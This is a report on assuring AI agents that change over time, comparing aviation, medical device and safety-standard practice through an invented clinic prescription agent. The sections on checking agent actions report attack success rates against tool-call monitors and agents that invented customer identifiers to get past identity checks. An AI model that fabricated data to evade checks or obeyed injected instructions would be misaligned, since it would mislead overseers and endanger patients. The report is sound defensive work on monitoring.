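# Assuring AI agents that keep changing: methods from aviation, medical devices and other safety-critical fields

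## Why one approval does not cover a system that keeps changing

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model. It pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Businesses and public bodies now give agents work in which a mistake can cost money or injure someone. Before they do so, they need assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, medical devices, cars, railways and nuclear plants have had to provide assurance for decades. Their products also change as engineers replace parts and rewrite software, and each industry has developed ways to keep a changing product acceptably safe. An AI agent can change faster than most of those products, sometimes without anyone deciding to change it.

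A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an infusion pump that can run too fast. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Engineers rarely eliminate risk and instead aim for a tolerable level. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for software assurance, ties that level to "the current values of society". Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. In regulated industries the authority is often a government body, while in a private contract the buyer often gives approval. A system's lifecycle runs from its first design through testing and use to its disposal.

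### What an approval certifies

The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that some property of a system stays within limits for a certain duration and under stated conditions, so assurance is tied to that duration and those conditions. The vocabulary leaves out the assurance of services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, and an agent whose supplier keeps updating its model can fairly be described as such a service.

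Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of airliner systems, a manufacturer should give convincing evidence that the worst failures will not occur in the service life of the aircraft type. That evidence has to hold for aircraft built to the approved design and flown and maintained by approved procedures, but it offers no such assurance for an aircraft that departs from any of these three conditions.

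*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and untested method for deciding when to put AI systems to use, applies the same reasoning to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In the example, whose figures are all made up, testers plant misleading notes in documents that the agent reads, and in 3 of 20 trials the agent attempts a refund above its limit. The developers then add a check on the company's server, outside the model, that rejects such refunds. Independent testers force 60 over-limit attempts, and none goes through. That result is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 6 percent, so the company permits only a pilot on 5 percent of customer requests for 30 days. The permission lapses early if anyone changes the model version, the tools or the server check. Like a typical approval, it covers one configuration (everything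 that determines the agent's behaviour at a given moment) and one intended use (the stated purpose for which the authority approves the system), and it rests on evidence from one date.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a large clinic uses an AI agent to handle 2,000 requests for repeat prescriptions a day. The agent reads each request, looks up the patient's record and either renews the prescription or passes the request to a clinician. Its intended use is limited to renewing medicines that a clinician has already put on the patient's repeat list, at the same dose. The agent runs on a general-purpose model that its supplier updates every six weeks, so each version handles about 84,000 requests. If the agent made a harmful error once in 10,000 requests, the clinic would have one every five days. At an error rate of 6 percent, the upper bound in the refund example, it would have 120 a day.

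| Part of the configuration | What it is | In the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained network, whose behaviour depends on its numerical weights | A general-purpose model on the supplier's servers |
| Instructions | Text that tells the model its task and its rules | "Renew only medicines on the repeat list, at the same dose" |
| Tools | Functions that the agent can call | Search the record, send a prescription to a pharmacy, message a clinician |
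| Permissions | What the tools may read or alter | Read the full record, issue repeats, leave doses alone |
| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps from one request to the next | Preferred pharmacies, corrections that clinicians have made |
| Data sources | Outside information that the agent consults | The clinic's list of approved medicines, a database of drug interactions |

The software around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools, memory and checks, is called the harness. The supplier controls the model, the clinic controls most of the harness, and other organisations maintain some of the data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks and their regulators, identifies an agent by a similar list, plus the person accountable for it and the time when the configuration was in force. It attaches evidence to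 the agent as an institution has set it up, not to the vendor's product, because what the agent can reach depends on how and where it is deployed. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials.

### Three sources of change

People can alter an agent without anyone at the clinic touching it. The clinic's supplier might release a new version of the model that handles badly written requests better, partly because it guesses more often at what a patient meant, and occasionally it guesses a dose. Someone can also alter an agent by editing one line of a text file or changing a tool on a server. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can take its local rules, including which actions need approval, from a plain text file called AGENTS.md, and how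 it can discover tools through a shared protocol from servers that others may run.

An agent can also alter itself. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into five recurring stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. In the learning stage, the agent may update its memory, its search indexes and even the policy by which it chooses actions. Engineers use the term "learning in service" for a system changing its own behaviour from experience after it has been put to use. At the clinic, a doctor twice approves an early repeat for a patient who is about to travel. The agent makes a note that travel justifies early repeats, and a month later applies it to a patient on opioid painkillers.

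Finally, an agent's surroundings can change while the agent stays the same. A manufacturer runs short of a common blood-pressure medicine, and within a week hundreds of patients ask the clinic for a substitute, a request that was rare in the tests before approval. *AssuranceOps*, an article from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a vision model that helps a ship avoid obstacles and may encounter fog, gradual camera wear or unfamiliar objects in a new port. The crew is also part of the surroundings, and may come to rely on the model in ways its designers did not expect.

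How a change can be noticed depends on its source. An update has a date and an author, so if the supplier announces it, someone can in principle question it before it takes effect. The agent's note about travel has no release date, but the harness can log what the agent writes to its memory. The shortage does not change the configuration, so comparing last month's agent with this month's would show no difference. Hsu and colleagues note more generally that an agent can move outside its safe limits without any explicit decision by the institution that runs it.

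*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two experiments on a trading agent whose permissions depended on the state of the evidence for its safety. In one, researchers replaced the model. The evidence about the old model no longer supported the claim that the agent traded safely, so the control software reduced what the agent was allowed to do. In the other, they kept the model, instructions, tools and credentials the same but moved the market from conditions that earlier tests had covered into new ones. The claim again lost its support, and the software again restricted the agent. The researchers wrote the rules that produced these results, so the experiments show that software can register when an internal or external change undermines a safety claim, but they don't measure how much more dangerous the agent had become.

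Voiding an approval whenever the system is updated can require unnecessary recertification and still miss other changes that matter. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate tied to a fingerprint of the agent's code and to the versions of its model and its ontology, the formal description of the concepts in its field. A change to any of the three invalidates the certificate. The clinic would need a new one every six weeks, even when an update made no difference to prescriptions. But the certificate could stay valid until its expiry date even if the agent wrote itself bad advice or a shortage changed what patients asked for, because neither event would necessarily change the code, model or ontology.

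The parts around an agent's model also need watching. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) traces many practical failures to these parts, such as out-of-date documents, expired permissions and tools whose data formats have changed. The researchers wrote the failure scenarios for their prototype themselves and have not yet compared them with independently reported failures, so their list shows where agents can break but gives little evidence of how often each part does.

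### Matching effort to consequence

No industry examines every system or every change with the same care. In aviation, engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have. This determines the software's level under DO-178C, the standard aviation authorities use to judge airborne software. The flight control computer is a typical case of Level A, the highest (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*), and passenger entertainment is an example of Level E, the lowest (*Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, 2019). Each level has objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that tests of the finished program cover its requirements. The more critical levels also require more checking by people independent of the development team.

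| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability of that failure, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 |
| C | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
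| D | Minor: some discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 |

The probabilities come from the FAA's guidance and apply to the failure of an aircraft function as a whole, whatever its cause, while the objectives apply to the software. Complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively, so the FAA also relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. The level determines how much of that work a developer must do.

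The international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, has a shorter scale. Software belongs to class A if its failure cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules. A good test record therefore does not lower the class. The standard's next edition may merge classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), but the Johner Institute does not expect publication before about 2029. If the clinic's agent counted as a medical device, and nothing outside the software caught its errors, it would fall into class C, because a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill. The same model could not injure anyone by answering questions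 about opening hours. The class depends on how the software is used, so giving the agent a new task may move it into a higher class even if its code stays the same.

### From a single approval to a lifecycle

Aviation has long required aircraft to remain airworthy after approval, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes some scheduled maintenance tasks into the certificate as limits on the approval. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* similarly covers hazards from design through production and use to disposal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar "total product lifecycle" approach to medical devices, and has applied it to software that learns from data, which its makers want to keep improving after it reaches patients.

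The methods that grew out of this view apply at different stages of a change. Suppose the clinic's supplier announces its next update. By then the clinic should have set software-enforced limits on what the agent may do, and decided whether it may keep learning or must have its learning frozen, as aviation authorities require. Someone has to judge whether the update needs a fresh approval or falls under a plan for future changes, like those the FDA can approve together with a device. Testers then compare the new version with the old one to catch unintended changes in behaviour, and the clinic works out how much of its earlier testing and experience still counts. It also revises its safety case, the structured argument that the agent is acceptably safe for this use in this setting. Once the new version is in use, staff watch for signs of trouble, report incidents and, if necessary, go back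 to the earlier version or retire the agent. Each step needs someone to do the checking, and someone must also take responsibility for a model that another company built and will change again in six weeks.

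## Setting the limits of operation and enforcing them

Before anyone can test whether the clinic's agent is safe, the clinic has to write down what the agent is for and under what conditions it may work. Makers of medical devices do this in a statement of intended use. Makers of automated vehicles and aircraft systems describe the permitted conditions, which they call an operating domain. Writing down limits doesn't prevent a system from exceeding them, so engineers have also developed ways to enforce them while the system is running.

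### Writing the limits

Under European law, a medical device's intended use includes what its manufacturer claims on the label, in the instructions and in sales material, so a company is not allowed to get approval for a narrow use and then advertise a wider one. In the United States, manufacturers also name the disease or condition the device treats or diagnoses and the patients it is for. Evidence that an infusion pump works for adults in hospital does not justify using the pump for newborns at home.

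An automated car's operating domain includes conditions such as road type and weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Designers of aircraft systems can often state the limits as numbers. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) lists flight time, cruising height, speed and area of operation among the limits that software can enforce on a drone.

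Every later check depends on these limits. Engineers look for hazards within them, and testers draw test cases from them. Staff need them to notice drift out of the operating domain and to judge whether a change is large enough to need new approval. If the clinic wrote only that its agent "helps patients with their medicines", two testers could reasonably disagree about whether to test questions on doses.

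A safety requirement differs from a description of what a system should do. Khlaaf contrasts two requirements for an automated car. The first is that the car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The second is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. Similarly, an agent that renews every prescription on time can harm a patient who should have stopped taking the medicine.

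### Can a general-purpose agent have limits?

A supplier may sell the same model for drafting letters, writing code and answering medical questions, and cannot list every use in advance. Khlaaf argues that the risks of a general model are intractable to evaluate because each application brings its own. She proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use, and points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

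For each use, assessors following Khlaaf's method consider the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, the groups the law protects from discrimination, and the assets at stake. They look for hazards where these combine. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses a cancer on a skin tone that was poorly represented in its training data. The method does not include a way to estimate how likely the hazards are, which Khlaaf regards as an open problem for AI.

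An organisation that deploys an agent can also limit what it is able to do. *ActGov* (2026) describes software that gives an agent only the tool permissions its current task requires, then checks each action against further rules. The clinic could write this operating-domain statement:

> The agent renews medicines that a clinician has put on a patient's repeat list, at the dose and quantity in the record. It serves registered patients aged 18 or over who write in English through the clinic's website. It may issue a repeat no earlier than 21 days after the last 28-day supply. It never issues opioids, and it issues blood thinners only if the record contains a blood test from the past 12 weeks. It can read the record, send a prescription to a pharmacy and message a clinician, but it cannot edit the repeat list or a dose. It works only while the record system and the drug-interaction database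 are responding and a clinician is on duty. It passes every other request to that clinician, including any that mentions a new symptom or a pregnancy.

This answers much of the objection, since an agent without a tool for changing doses cannot change one, whatever its model can do elsewhere. But the clinic has much less control over what patients write. Ordinary software can check most of the statement, which refers to facts in the record or to the agent's permissions, but checking its last sentence requires someone or something to understand a patient's message.

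### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simpler, verified component watches a complex one in operation and takes over when the complex one nears a limit. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Nagarajan and colleagues trace to a 1998 conference paper on upgrading control systems safely. The Boeing 777, an early example, has a normal flight controller that runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and a simpler secondary controller that draws on the older 747.

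A Simplex system has an untrusted component, which does the main job, and a fallback, which can do less but which engineers have verified. A monitor watches the system's state, and a switching condition determines when the fallback takes control. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the switching condition with a car heading straight for a wall. Suppose the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so at a distance of *d* metres it can avoid the wall only if

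*h* = 2*d* − *v*² ≥ 0.

A car travelling at 4 metres per second, 8 metres from the wall, has *h* = 0 and can just stop in time. At 5 metres per second from the same distance, *h* is −9 and a crash is inevitable, even though the car has not hit anything yet. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes while *h* is still slightly above zero. Until then, it passes the driver's commands through unchanged.

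Engineers often cannot work out this boundary in advance for a complicated machine. The monitor can instead keep simulating the fallback from the current position and switch to it when the simulated fallback is about to fail. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this on F-16 fighters, with the human pilot as the untrusted component. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

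Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated account by the aircraft's maker, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then set it to act within the last 1.5 seconds in which a recovery was still possible, by which time an alert pilot would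 already have pulled up.

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this pattern into a standard for aircraft, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to verifying a complex function at design time. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on that edition, explain that under its draft the monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. In the draft, another verified component checks incoming data before the others use it.

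Under the draft, designers must also compare the complex function's intended range of operation with what the safety components cover. Every point in that range must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid operation there. In a German study of cargo drones, for example, the monitor checks whether the aircraft has crossed a boundary around its permitted area, and the fallback ends the flight before the aircraft reaches a populated area.

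The untrusted component does not need the same verification because its commands take effect only while the fallback can still recover the system. If the monitor, switch and fallback are correct, the guarantee holds for any pilot or program in the untrusted role. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat this safety verification when they change the main controller. This is the main attraction for a clinic whose model changes every six weeks. ASTM also lists upgrades after certification among the standard's benefits.

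In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a system that checks its fallback's commands during operation, so engineers don't have to verify the fallback in advance. This allowed them to use neural networks in simulated groups of F-16s and still prove that the aircraft would not collide, a guarantee that depends on the checks.

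Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance adds parts that can fail and does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. They advise against it where a simple controller would do the job. The clinic should consider this advice, because a web form and a few rules could handle patients who only need to pick a medicine from their repeat list. The agent is worth using for patients who explain what they need in their own words.

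### Checking an agent's actions against explicit rules

| Part | Auto GCAS | The clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | The pilot | The agent and its model |
| Monitor | Software that compares a predicted recovery path with the terrain | Software that compares each proposed prescription with the record and the clinic's rules |
| Switching condition | The recovery path is about to meet the ground | A rule fails, or data that it needs are missing |
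| Fallback | Roll level and pull up | Withhold the prescription and pass the request to a clinician |

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole pattern to chemical plants. When equipment fails, a language model proposes a recovery action, and a separate validator checks it against the plant's permitted states or in a simulation. If the validator rejects the proposal, it returns the reason and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, an engineered safety procedure takes over. The paper provides two simulated plants for testing such designs but reports no performance figures.

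Measured results come mostly from office and customer-service tasks. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. Its rules are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The monitor allows a call only if a rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the software can evaluate all of this without error, so missing data block a call. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and can be used only once. Text in a document saying that the customer has agreed does not count as confirmation. The researchers proved that the program applies these rules correctly to any history of events.

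They tested it with five Qwen models on simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks, using 45 rules for 43 tools. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. They made none with the monitor, which follows from the design because the same rules define and block forbidden calls. The researchers also had a model judge whether agents broke the original written policies, and ran a second benchmark in which attackers try to misdirect an agent.

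| Measure | No monitor | Monitor that explains its refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Conversations in which the judge found a breach of written policy | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded through direct instructions to the agent | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded through material the agent read | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed in the attack benchmark | 53.1% | 12.5% |

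The small fall in completed customer-service tasks could be due to chance. When the monitor refused calls without explanation, completion fell further, to 68.9 percent. The judge still found breaches with the monitor in place, partly because the judge made mistakes and partly because the rules covered only the parts of each policy that software could enforce at a tool call. The proofs do not show whether any rules are missing.

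Completion of ordinary tasks collapsed in the attack benchmark because the researchers let the agent read but not change anything, so it failed at legitimate work that required changes. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75 percent while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. An agent that can't change anything is easy to protect, but the clinic's agent has to issue prescriptions. The telecom result is therefore the better guide to what such a monitor can do for an agent that still has to be useful.

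Blocking an agent's unsafe actions does not ensure that it completes its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks. In one design, the same model planned each action, proposed it and checked it against the policy. Such checks intercepted up to 94 percent of actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. They often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. After a block, they completed the task in 21 percent of cases at best, and in almost none of the harder retail tasks. Designs with a checker also processed 2 to 2.8 times as much text as those without one.

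This was a harsh test of a weak version of the pattern. The checker was an unverified language model, and the software let the last proposal through after three rejected attempts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with ordinary code. Short checks on tool inputs and database records can raise the number of completed tasks, because they stop an agent from silently corrupting a record and making the task unrecoverable.

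A monitor also does little to change what the agent tries to do. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that enforcement reduced leaks of forbidden data by 6 to 31 percentage points across six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. If the clinic's rules fail to forbid a harmful action, the monitor will not make the agent less likely to take it.

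### Where an agent differs from an aircraft

Auto GCAS works from height, speed and terrain, which instruments and maps can supply. Some facts that matter at the clinic are as easy to check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) suggests enforcing a rule at run time when software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule leaves little to judgment, and a mistake would be hard to undo. In the paper's invented example of a purchasing agent, "buy only from approved vendors" meets these conditions, but "rank suppliers fairly" needs careful design, audits and human review. The clinic's rules on doses, intervals and blood tests also meet the conditions, so the clinic can enforce them at run time.

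Suppose a patient writes, "My ankles have been swelling since spring. Can I have my amlodipine as usual?" Amlodipine, a blood-pressure medicine, can cause swollen ankles. The medicine is on the repeat list, the dose matches and the supply is due, so the request passes every check against the record. But a clinician would probably ask about the swelling before renewing the prescription.

The clinic could search messages for words such as "swelling", but patients describe symptoms in too many ways for a list to catch them all. A second language model would catch more, but nobody could verify it the way engineers verify a pull-up manoeuvre. ActGov uses a model only to sort information into fixed categories, then applies ordinary rules to those categories. The rules are easy to inspect, but if the model puts the message under "no new symptom", they will approve the prescription.

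An agent can also do harm without using a tool, for example by telling a patient who missed a tablet to take two the next day. Sankar and colleagues' monitor checks only tool calls, and five kinds of medical attack, including efforts to make the agent ignore a patient's allergies, still succeeded in 21 to 37 percent of direct attempts. The clinic could limit the agent to messages that a clinician has approved in advance. Ordinary checks could then cover its replies, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility the clinic wanted from it.

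The clinic does have a fallback, which is to withhold a prescription and ask a clinician. But if the monitor referred 10 percent of requests, clinicians would receive 200 a day and, at three minutes each, need ten hours to review them. Waiting can also be dangerous, because a patient with epilepsy who runs out of tablets may have a seizure. The reasoning in ASTM's standard implies that the clinic should let the agent work only when a clinician can take over in time, which is why the clinic's operating-domain statement requires a clinician on duty.

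An agent also needs earlier checks than an aircraft. An aircraft approaches the ground continuously, so a monitor can wait until the last moment to intervene. An agent can cross a boundary in a single tool call, and nobody can recall a tablet that a patient has swallowed, so the check must come before every call that matters. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) goes a step earlier and has the agent submit its whole plan, with irreversible steps marked, before it uses any tool. The clinic could also hold each prescription for half an hour before sending it, to give a clinician time to cancel it.

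A series of permitted actions can add up to harm. The clinic's statement allows a repeat 21 days after the last 28-day supply. A patient who asked every 21 days would receive about 17 supplies a year instead of 13, an extra four months of medicine, without any single renewal breaking the rule. The clinic can fix this by limiting the yearly total, and Sankar and colleagues' rules can express such a limit because they can refer to past events. But someone has to foresee the problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that run-time monitors for agents offer guarantees over only one or a few steps, and that no current system can reliably ensure, at scale, that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe.

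When the supplier updates the model, the clinic's checks on doses and intervals still apply, as long as every prescription passes through them. But the new version may interpret the message about swollen ankles differently, give patients different advice or pass twice as many requests to clinicians. The clinic has to test those behaviours again after each update.

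## Freezing what a system has learned before it enters service

If the clinic's agent keeps learning after its approval, the test results behind that approval gradually stop applying to the system in use. Aviation authorities avoid this by allowing systems to learn only during development. Developers train a system on data, verify what it has learned, and then freeze it. The aircraft flies with that version until they have verified another.

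The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls a system that stays fixed in use "learned AI" and one that keeps adapting "learning AI". Developers can assess a learned system as part of its design. They may use data recorded in service to train a better version, but that version must also go through safety assurance. For a learning system, the FAA concludes that "it is not possible to qualify each version", so developers would have to show that the learning itself is safe.

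Aviation already uses learned systems. ACAS X, the latest standard for avoiding mid-air collisions, uses risk models that developers produced with machine learning, whereas engineers designed its predecessor's logic scenario by scenario. Aircraft do not retrain these models in flight.

### From training data to a frozen model

In conventional airborne software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this with a neural network's weights, because training sets them and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished product, an approach it calls learning assurance. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving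 machine learning, places a W-shaped process for the learned part alongside the V for everything else.

One example in EASA's 2024 guidance is a visual landing system, developed with the company Daedalean, that uses a camera to find the runway during an approach. The developers of such a system first state how accurately it must locate the runway, in what weather and light, and from what distances. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, treat these descriptions of the operating domain as central to learning assurance. Nobody can trace a particular output to the requirement that produced it, but the developers can show that they trained and tested the system for the conditions in which the output occurred.

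The developers then collect images, label the runways in them and record where each image came from. They set aside separate images for training, for tuning and for the final test. If wet runways at dusk are missing from all three sets, the system can score well and still fail on a rainy evening. EASA therefore expects them to show that the data represent the whole operating domain.

During training, developers have to balance two kinds of error. A network that is too simple misses real patterns, while one that is too flexible memorises accidental features of its training images. When training ends, testers measure the model's performance on images set aside for testing. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, EASA asks for a numerical bound on how well the results will carry over to new inputs, and for evidence that the model is stable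 and robust throughout its operating domain. For example, a smear on the lens should not change the system's estimate of where the runway is.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence such a bound can require. If a model errs on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it completes *n* independent test cases without an error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model errs at a rate of *p*, its chance of handling *n* independent cases without an error falls to about 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases, testers therefore need about 30,000 cases without an error. The calculation assumes that the cases resemble real use and that the model stays the same. If the model changed after case 15,000, testers would have only half the cases they need for each version.

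Because testing cannot be exhaustive, researchers have also developed tools that prove properties of a network mathematically. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that one of the first, Reluplex, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Each proof applies to a particular set of weights, so anyone who trains the network further has to run the proof again.

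The verified model must then run on the aircraft's computer. Engineers convert it to a suitable format and often store its weights at lower precision to save memory. These changes can alter its outputs, so they verify the converted model on that computer and test it again as part of the whole system. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists configuration control and performance monitoring as parts of AI assurance. Developers need to know exactly which data, weights and software belong to the version in service.

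### What aviation rules allow

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Learning must take place offline, and developers must introduce new versions through "controlled and documented change processes". EASA describes this as its position "at this stage". The proposal also limits how critical an AI system's function may be.

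EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI covers AI that assists people and AI that acts under their oversight (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards those more specific requirements.

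EASA also publishes a concept paper, which sets out its thinking before it makes binding rules. The version released for comment in June 2026, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This addition doesn't by itself permit a model to keep learning in service. A developer can let a controller practise millions of landings in a simulator, then freeze it before it flies a real aircraft. EASA's (2026) announcement also lists symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions, but not learning in service.

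Advanced automation covers operations in which a human user may be "either remotely present, or not present". mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the paper's opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee such a system. A remote person can step in when alerted, or a separate technical system can take over the human's monitoring role. The paper also covers language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. It excludes artificial general intelligence, which "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

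The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic. It warns that a system may adapt in ways that make it perform worse, or learn something that is wrong or true only in a few cases. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

Industry and regulators have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. SAE International, a US standards organisation, calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls it ED-324. The first issue covers only models that developers have trained offline on labelled examples and that do not adapt in service. It also excludes functions above Level C, the middle of the five software levels, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft. The draft treats a deployed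 model as ordinary software, which either qualifies or does not.

Agreement on even this narrow scope has taken longer than planned. The first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE had aimed to publish by the end of 2025, and the committee later moved the date to June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would add is due in June 2027.

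The clinic's model would fall outside the first issue for two reasons. First, developers train general-purpose language models mostly to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning, so labelled examples account for only part of the training. Second, a wrong prescription can kill, which puts the task above Level C. The clinic can still follow the same sequence of work, but its case is harder than the one the committee has chosen to start with.

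ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, reports that under draft European rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines, models that keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Medical device regulators allow more change, since they can approve some retraining in advance.

### A flight controller that learned in the air

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used a modified F-15 fighter to flight-test a controller that kept learning. The aim was to help a pilot keep control after damage or a failure that nobody had foreseen. Such situations are hard for a frozen controller to handle because its designers can prepare it only for the failures they think of.

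A reference model in the aircraft's computer described how the F-15 ought to respond when the pilot moved the stick. A conventional control program calculated the control-surface movements that should produce this response. A neural network added a correction based on the difference between the intended and actual responses. The network's weights changed during the flight to reduce the remaining difference.

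NASA confined the learning to that correction. The reference model stayed fixed, software limited the network's commands, and the pilot could return to the aircraft's conventional controls. The engineers also simulated the failures in software instead of damaging the aircraft, so they could remove a failure as quickly as they introduced it.

In one set of flights, NASA locked one side of the horizontal tail, which made the aircraft roll when the pilot tried to raise or lower the nose. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. But when pilots tried to fly in formation, the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll, because the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's reactions reinforced each other.

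In other flights, the engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth reported in 2008 that the network increased the stability margins and brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model. However, the network's weights kept changing as the pilot continued to manoeuvre.

These flights are good evidence that learning in service can help with a problem that a fixed controller handles badly. They also show that learning can improve one aspect of a system's behaviour while making another worse, even when the learning part is small and instruments measure its errors almost immediately. NASA had a trained pilot on board and a conventional controller to fall back on, so a failed experiment could end with a change of control mode.

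An agent at a clinic gets much poorer feedback. If it renews a prescription it should have questioned, the patient may feel ill weeks later, see a different doctor and never mention the renewal. The agent may record the request as a success because nobody complained.

### Frozen weights in a changing agent

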